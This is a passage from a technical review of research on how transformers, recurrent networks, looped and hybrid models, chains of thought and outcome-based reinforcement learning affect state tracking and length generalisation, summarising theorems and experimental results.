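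| Gated DeltaNet | Linear | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Recurrent network with input-controlled gates | Linear | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Simple recurrent network with tanh | Nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Some linear models did reach the maximum test length. This is compatible with the theorem, which shows that errors persist but not that they must be large. The theorem also does not cover rounding, which is a nonlinear operation. Gated DeltaNet succeeded at much greater lengths on variable assignments, but those networks were larger. The programs in that task also contained assignments that replaced old values, which may have erased accumulated errors.

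### Looped transformers

A transformer can also reuse weights by sending its output through the same layers several times. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this on questions that combine two facts, such as who is married to the performer of a song. They trained networks on 40,000 invented facts. About 5 per cent of these facts never appeared in a training question that combined two facts, and the test questions combined only those facts.

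A four-layer transformer whose layers ran twice learned to answer these questions. An ordinary eight-layer transformer answered none correctly, however long it trained. It can represent everything the looped network computes, because its upper four layers could be copies of its lower four, so the difference is in what training finds. To answer a two-step question, an ordinary transformer needs the second fact in its later layers, but nothing in training favors storing a fact there if it has appeared only on its own. A looped transformer uses the same layers for both steps, so a fact stored once is available in both.

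Kohli and colleagues' networks can also combine more facts than they did in training when they run more loops at test time. But with too many loops, correct answers can become wrong again, which the researchers call *overthinking*. Earlier, in 2025, Ying Fan and colleagues found that looped transformers handle longer inputs better on parity and binary addition. Their method matches the number of loops to the length of the input, so someone has to know in advance how much computation a problem needs.

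In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined what both kinds of looped transformer compute. They trained three-layer networks to follow up to 11 links in a graph of facts, using only the final answers as targets. The network whose number of loops matched the input length kept the current point of the path at a fixed position and selected the next link in each loop. The other network, trained with varying numbers of loops, moved the state along the sequence, so that each position computed its own point from the previous position's point.

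Both continued these procedures beyond the training length. In questions with 14 links, Liang and colleagues replaced the state at the twelfth position with one from a path that started elsewhere. The next position continued the new path in 56 per cent of cases. On much longer paths, the states became unreliable and the networks rarely corrected their errors. In some tasks, the networks reached correct answers through shortcuts, without consistently representing the intermediate steps.

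Looping also doesn't remove the depth limit that Mozer and colleagues describe. Each loop adds layers to the computation, but the state still moves up through the layers as the sequence goes on. A model with a fixed number of loops therefore cannot track an arbitrary state indefinitely.

### Hybrids at the scale of language models

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers, which track state, with attention layers, which recall details, and some tasks need both. Suppose a program stores a long list of bits, keeps five positions in variables, swaps the variables many times and then reads the bit at one of those positions. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention can output that bit at every length. A recurrent network alone cannot, and neither can a transformer alone if the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ. In their experiments, the hybrid stayed almost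 perfect as the task grew, while the other two got worse.

They then trained Olmo Hybrid, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on up to 6 trillion tokens (pieces of text). It closely follows Olmo 3, an earlier transformer of the same size, but uses Gated DeltaNet instead of attention in three of every four layers. Olmo Hybrid needed 49 per cent fewer tokens to match Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects, and 35 per cent fewer to match its loss on web text. On a test of recall from inputs of 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, partly because Olmo Hybrid used a different method for adapting to long texts. With Olmo 3's method, it scored 76.9.

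### Better representation or easier learning?

Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models under matched conditions and fitted their loss with

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. If transformers were unable to represent something important in ordinary text, we would expect a higher $E$, the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data. The fits show no clear difference in $E$. The reliable difference is in $B$, which is 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. With their exponent of 0.22, and everything else equal, the hybrid would need about 43 per cent fewer tokens to reduce the last term to the same value. These results suggest that the hybrid learns the same things from less data.

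Merrill and colleagues argue that better representation makes learning easier. In their model, text contains many small tasks, and a network that can represent a task with a compact rule needs fewer examples than one that must approximate it with a large lookup table. However, their experiments give reason to doubt that state tracking explains the gain. Removing negative eigenvalues reduced a small hybrid's accuracy on a state-tracking task with 128 updates from nearly perfect to 36 per cent, but hardly affected language modelling. At a billion parameters, the average error on their language benchmarks was 0.669 bits per byte with negative eigenvalues and 0.667 without, compared with 0.682 for the transformer.

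Olmo Hybrid doesn't seem to have learned the hardest kind of state tracking from text either. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, it and Olmo 3 both did no better than chance on programs with variable swaps, whatever the length. Olmo Hybrid has the layers needed to represent a solution, and small networks with such layers learn one when trained directly on the task.

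The gains are therefore better evidence of easier learning than of an ability that transformers lack. Differences in what the networks can represent may still contribute to the gains in a simpler way. Even without negative eigenvalues, one layer of Gated DeltaNet can remember the latest value of a variable, a task on which transformers often fail at longer lengths. Text probably requires this more often than composing permutations. Merrill and colleagues mention more stable training as another possible cause, and their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

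## What intermediate steps and rewards change

Recurrence and looping add computation steps inside a network. A chain of thought adds them through the network's output, with one more pass through the layers for each symbol written.

### What a chain adds to representation

Without a chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth can compute only functions in TC0. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises what longer chains make possible. A transformer whose chain can grow in proportion to the input can compose permutations of five objects by writing down the arrangement after each one. If the chain can grow polynomially, two layers are enough to compute anything that polynomial-size circuits can.

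Transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if there is no limit on the length of their chain of intermediate steps. A Turing machine moves along a tape of cells, each holding one symbol. At each step, it uses a fixed table to determine what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on its current state and the symbol in the current cell. A transformer can imitate the machine by writing one record per step. Applying the table is easy, but reading a cell is harder because the transformer has to find the most recent record of a change to that cell.

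Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that most of these constructions assume a maximum input length. They prove that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. Its position encodings eventually repeat, and very small shares of attention round to zero.

Unlimited precision does not remove every obstacle. Qiao and colleagues consider transformers with $L$ layers and no layer normalisation, in which positions attend only backwards. Changing one earlier symbol then changes the output by at most a constant times

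$$\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}.$$

With three layers, this factor is 0.21 for 100 symbols and 0.0002 for a million. Suppose the transformer must score each symbol it writes above the alternatives by some fixed margin. If two strings are long enough and differ only in one early bit, it then writes the same first symbol for both, therefore the same second symbol, and so on to the same final answer. Under this condition, a chain of thought does not help even with parity. To simulate every Turing machine, networks of this kind must either grow or use ever smaller margins as inputs get longer.

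### Parity with the intermediate products supplied

Training on a hidden parity fails because the gradient hardly depends on which bits are hidden. Kim and Suzuki remove this difficulty by adding intermediate results to the training data. Suppose that there are eight input bits, written as signs, and that the label is the product of bits 1, 3, 4 and 6. The data then also contain

$$x_9=x_1x_3,\qquad x_{10}=x_4x_6,\qquad x_{11}=x_9x_{10},$$

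where $x_{11}$ is the label.

Their one-layer transformer computes each new value by applying a fixed function $\phi$ to $z$, a weighted average of the earlier values. The attention weights depend only on positions. Because $\phi(1)=\phi(-1)=1$ and $\phi(0)=-1$, the function turns the average of two signs into their product. For example, +1 and −1 average to 0, and $\phi$ gives −1. The network therefore only has to learn which two positions to attend to for each new value.

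At the start of training, it attends equally to all eight inputs when it predicts $x_9$. For small averages, $\phi(z)$ is approximately $-1+cz^2$, and $z^2$ contains the product of every pair of inputs. Only the product of inputs 1 and 3 correlates with $x_9$. To leading order, a gradient step changes the attention score of position $j$ in proportion to

$$E[x_9\,z\,(x_j-z)],$$

which is 3/32 for positions 1 and 3 and −1/32 for the other six. After one large step, nearly all the attention is on positions 1 and 3, and $\phi$ returns their product.

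The same step also teaches the network the other products. Training here uses *teacher forcing*, which means the network receives the true earlier values instead of its own predictions, so it can learn that $x_{11}$ is the product of $x_9$ and $x_{10}$ before it can compute either of them. Every product is a separate two-bit problem, so one gradient step is enough for all of them, however many bits are hidden. With $d$ input bits, the signal on the right positions is about $1/d^2$, and the number of examples has to grow only slightly faster than $d^2$.

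For training without intermediate products, Kim and Suzuki prove an exponential lower bound on the number of gradient steps only when the number of training examples is also exponential. If the number of examples is on the order of $d^{11+\epsilon}$, their bound is about $d^{\epsilon/4}$ steps. For $d=64$ bits and $\epsilon=1$, ignoring constants, that is about three steps with $5\times10^{21}$ examples. At realistic sizes, the theorems therefore guarantee only a small advantage from intermediate products, and the experiments are better evidence.

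These experiments used 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with up to 32 hidden. At 32 hidden bits, a transformer trained only on the final answer made no progress in 350 passes through the data, while one trained with teacher forcing solved the task. A third transformer had to continue from its own intermediate results. It learned some of the products but never predicted the answer, because errors in early products caused errors in the later ones.

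A filter solved this problem by blocking each level of products until the level below gave informative results. The network checked for this using extra unlabelled strings. In theory, with this filter and weights rounded to whole numbers, each gradient step solves one level, so five steps are enough for 32 hidden bits.

In all the successful versions, someone who knows the hidden bits has to write out the products for training. For each of the 16 lowest products, the network then only has to pick the right pair of bits from 2,016 possible pairs, rather than search through sets of 32 bits.

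### Learning to track permutations

Since parity is in TC0, a transformer doesn't need a chain of thought to represent it. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that gradient descent can also teach a one-layer transformer a task that is complete for NC1, namely tracking a value through a list of permutations. A problem with three instructions looks like this:

$$x_1=g_1(x_0),\quad x_2=g_2(x_1),\quad x_3=g_3(x_2),\quad x_0=y_0.$$

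Each $g$ is a permutation, and $y_0$ is the starting value. The transformer writes $x_1=y_1$, then $x_2=y_2$, then $x_3=y_3$.

To find $y_3$, the transformer needs the instruction with $x_2$ on the right and its own latest answer, $x_2=y_2$. Attention can find both by matching the name $x_2$, so the transformer needs no positional information. The feedforward part then applies the permutation to the value $y_2$.

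Training in the proof has two stages. First, the feedforward part trains on problems with a single instruction, which have no irrelevant lines, and learns to apply every permutation to every value. Then the attention part trains on problems with two instructions and learns to pick out the relevant lines. The proof simplifies this task by fixing most of the attention weights at zero.

The structure of the actions determines how much longer the test problems can be than the training problems. If each action turns a dial with six positions, exactly one turn takes the dial from position 2 to position 5. For actions like these, a transformer trained on problems with one and two instructions provably solves problems with up to about $d^{c}$ instructions, where $d$ is the size of the vocabulary and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the actions are instead permutations of five objects, 24 of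 the 120 move the object in place 2 to place 5, and the theorem guarantees success only up to twice the training length.

Huang, Wen and colleagues explain the difference by how sharply attention focuses on the two relevant lines. If a wrong instruction often gives the right answer, training can reach a very low loss while some attention still goes to irrelevant lines. Longer problems contain more of these lines, so more attention is misplaced. Ignoring constants, a misplaced share of $\epsilon$ in training becomes about $L\epsilon/(1+L\epsilon)$ with $L$ instructions. For 100 instructions, the misplaced share is about 1 per cent if $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, but 50 per cent if $\epsilon$ is 0.01.

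However, a wrong instruction still gives the right result about equally often in both tasks. A random permutation of five objects moves a given object to the right place one time in five, and a random turn of the six-position dial is right one time in six. Another possible cause, based on the proof, is that with permutations the trained feedforward part gives unequal weight to the instruction and the current value, which makes it harder for attention to balance the two lines. The theorem also does not prove that a model trained on short permutation problems fails on problems more than twice as long.

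The transformer can learn to solve longer problems through self-training. It solves problems twice as long as those it trained on, then trains on its own solutions. By the theorem, these solutions are almost always correct, so the process can repeat. After a number of rounds proportional to $\log d$, the transformer can solve problems of any length the vocabulary allows. The vocabulary limits the length because every variable in a problem needs a different name.

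In experiments, a one-layer transformer trained with Adam on problems with five instructions was almost perfect on the dial task with up to 160 instructions. On permutations of five objects, it worked only on problems a few times longer than those in training. After self-training on problems with 10, 20 and then 40 instructions, it was nearly perfect on permutations too, with up to 160 instructions. A problem counted as solved only if every step the transformer wrote was right.

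### Why a finite alphabet limits longer chains

A result about C-RASP, the counting language that characterises where length generalisation should succeed, seems at first to contradict this. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that if a C-RASP program using a finite alphabet can decide a yes-or-no question by writing a chain of thought, then the question is in TC0, however long the chain is.

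The proof bounds the information the program has about the input when it starts to write. Apart from the last few symbols, the program has only a fixed number of counts, such as the number of 1s so far, each at most the input length $n$. Five counts, for example, have at most about $n^5$ combinations. Each combination determines the entire chain and so the final answer. A constant-depth circuit with majority gates can therefore compute the counts and look up the answer in a table, without working through the chain. Computing the table might take enormous effort, but the definition of TC0 limits only the circuit's size and depth.

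If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such program can compose permutations of five objects. In that case, the idealised learner described earlier, which picks nearly the simplest transformer that fits all short examples, fails on this task even with a chain of thought. It fails in the same way as on copying and addition, repeatedly and at fast-growing test lengths.

A chain still helps with parity, which no C-RASP program can compute without one. For 11010, the program in Kraus and colleagues writes "even, odd, even, odd". It alternates until the chain has one more symbol than the input has 1s, and the last symbol is the answer. The program can do this by comparing two counts. The usual chain gives the parity after every bit, so a program writing it has to find the next bit to process, and counting gives no general way to do that.

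### Markers and records of changes

Two additions let C-RASP programs simulate any Turing machine. The first is an unlimited supply of markers, with a different one for each cell of the tape, so that a record can include the marker of the cell it describes. The program can check whether two markers are the same or consecutive, but it can't treat any individual marker specially.

Neither markers nor counting can determine which record of a cell is the latest, so the second addition is to record changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the chain later contains the changes 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1 for that cell. It has changed to 1 twice and from 1 once, so it now contains 1, regardless of the order in which the records are read.

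For a one-tape machine, the chain needs four symbols per step: the state, the cell's marker, a separator and the change. With an unlimited supply of markers, the idealised learner can learn any function a Turing machine can compute, and its solution also works on longer inputs.

The two papers make different assumptions about the learner, the alphabet and the range of lengths:

| Result | Learner | Alphabet | Test lengths | What it can learn |
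|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Wen and colleagues | Gradient descent on a simplified transformer, with self-training for permutations | A different name for each variable in a problem | Limited by the vocabulary | Tracking permutations |
| Kraus and colleagues, without markers | Idealised | Finite | Unlimited | Only problems in TC0 |
| Kraus and colleagues, with markers | Idealised | Unlimited supply of markers | Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

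Kraus and colleagues note that the variable names in the permutation task serve the same purpose as the markers. The names also remove the need to find the latest value, because each name receives a value only once. The theorem about gradient descent doesn't provide a single network that works for all lengths. Problems with more variables than the vocabulary has names need a larger network and new training.

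The finite-alphabet limit matters less in practice because every language model has a maximum input length. A few thousand markers would be enough for inputs of a few thousand symbols, but the model would have to learn to use all of them.

Kraus and colleagues tested both additions on transformers with 25 million parameters and examples of length up to 30. During training, they started the markers at random points in their order so that the examples also included the markers needed for longer problems.

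On parity, the chain that records only changes kept working up to 60 bits, while the usual chain failed. On permutations of five objects, markers alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved the results further. Markers also helped with evaluating formulas made of AND, OR and NOT. In a simpler version of the permutation task with two kinds of object, markers greatly reduced copying errors, which left errors in updating the state as the main problem on long lists. Recording changes kept these rare.

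These figures come from the three best of several runs, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer problems. Permutations remained difficult. After training on lengths up to 50, only one run with both additions worked on longer lists.

### When several sources supply the steps

Chains of thought often come from several sources. A collection of maths solutions, for example, may contain worked explanations from one source and computer programs from another. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) study sources that reach the same final answers through different but correct steps.

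Their theorems concern generators that compute a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits, write a 1 if the sum is at least 0 and a 0 otherwise, then repeat with the new bit included. An efficient algorithm can learn such a generator from its chains, because every bit provides an example of the same simple rule. Learning it from the final answers alone is hard under standard cryptographic assumptions.

With two sources, learning can become hard again, even if every chain is labeled with its source. In the proof, the first source's chains contain no useful information when the answer is 0, and the data include its chains only for questions with that answer. The same is true of the second source for questions with answer 1. Every chain in the data is correct, but a learner can get nothing from them beyond the final answers.

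The learner can still imitate each source on the questions that source answered. For a new question, it can produce two chains, one of which will probably be right, but deciding which source to imitate is hard.

Learning can also be hard when each question goes to a random source and the chains are not labeled by source. If the learner could pick out the chains from one source, a small number of them would be enough. Joshi and colleagues prove that without these labels, learning is hard with any polynomial number of chains. Their proof needs the number of sources to grow slowly with the size of the problem, but they conjecture that two sources are enough to make learning hard.

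The problem becomes manageable if the learner can choose which questions to request chains for. It starts with many questions and their final answers, and in each round it requests chains for a small batch of them from a single source. It concentrates on questions that its earlier predictors got wrong and then combines all the predictors, which lets it reach any desired accuracy. Higher accuracy requires more rounds but not more chains per round.

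The hardness results apply to every efficient learning algorithm, including SGD, but they are about the worst case. They show that correct steps are not always enough, though ordinary collections of solutions may be easier to learn from.

### Rewards for the final answer only

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own chain of intermediate steps and receives a reward if the final answer is right. *Policy gradient* methods then change the weights to make rewarded chains more likely. In the setting that Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues study in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), the success of this method depends on whether the training data contain enough easy problems.

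The task has two separate chains of $n$ points. The model receives all the links and a starting point, and has to name the last point in the same chain. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can always do this in a single step. With intermediate steps, one layer is enough, because the model can follow the links one at a time.

The reward doesn't require an efficient route. A model that mostly moves backwards along the right chain, and only sometimes forwards, will eventually reach the end and earn the same reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues nevertheless prove that training leads to forward steps, if a fixed share of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end. For a share $s$, the training time needed to make every step a forward one with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ is at most on the order of

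$$\frac{n^2}{s\,\epsilon^2}.$$

What the model learns also works from starting points farther away than any in training.

If every training problem instead starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model barely changes until it has trained for a time exponential in $n$. This is because an untrained model sometimes jumps to a distant point or to the other chain. After such a jump, symmetry makes both ends equally likely, so the reward no longer depends on the starting point.

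Suppose each step has a 10 per cent chance of such a jump. From five steps away, the model avoids all jumps at most 59 per cent of the time, so its chance of a reward is at most 80 per cent. From 100 steps away, its chance is at most 50.001 per cent. At that distance, a small improvement in the weights barely changes the reward, so the gradient is close to zero. Easy problems provide a usable gradient, and the model learns from them the same step that it needs for hard problems.

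The proof starts from a model that already prefers forward steps to backward ones, so reinforcement learning strengthens an existing tendency here. It also assumes exact gradients, fixed value weights and a one-layer transformer without softmax. The positive theorem requires a gap between the easy and hard problems, although experiments suggest that this condition is unnecessary.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested the prediction on systems of arithmetic equations, using two language models. One was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general model from 2024, and the other had already trained on written solutions to easier problems of the same kind. Difficulty measures how much reasoning a problem requires. All accuracies in the table are for the hardest problems, which had difficulty 15 for the first model and 20 for the second.

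| Model | Difficulty of the training problems | Accuracy on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 only | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 10 | 91.6% |
| Model trained on easier solutions | 20 only | 43.2% |
| Model trained on easier solutions | 1 to 20 | 84.8% |
| Model trained on easier solutions | 1 to 17 | 78.7% |

Both models did much better on the hardest problems when training included easy ones, even if it left out the hardest ones. Easy problems still helped in a further experiment that kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems fixed, so greater variety alone does not explain the result. Training only on very easy problems also failed.
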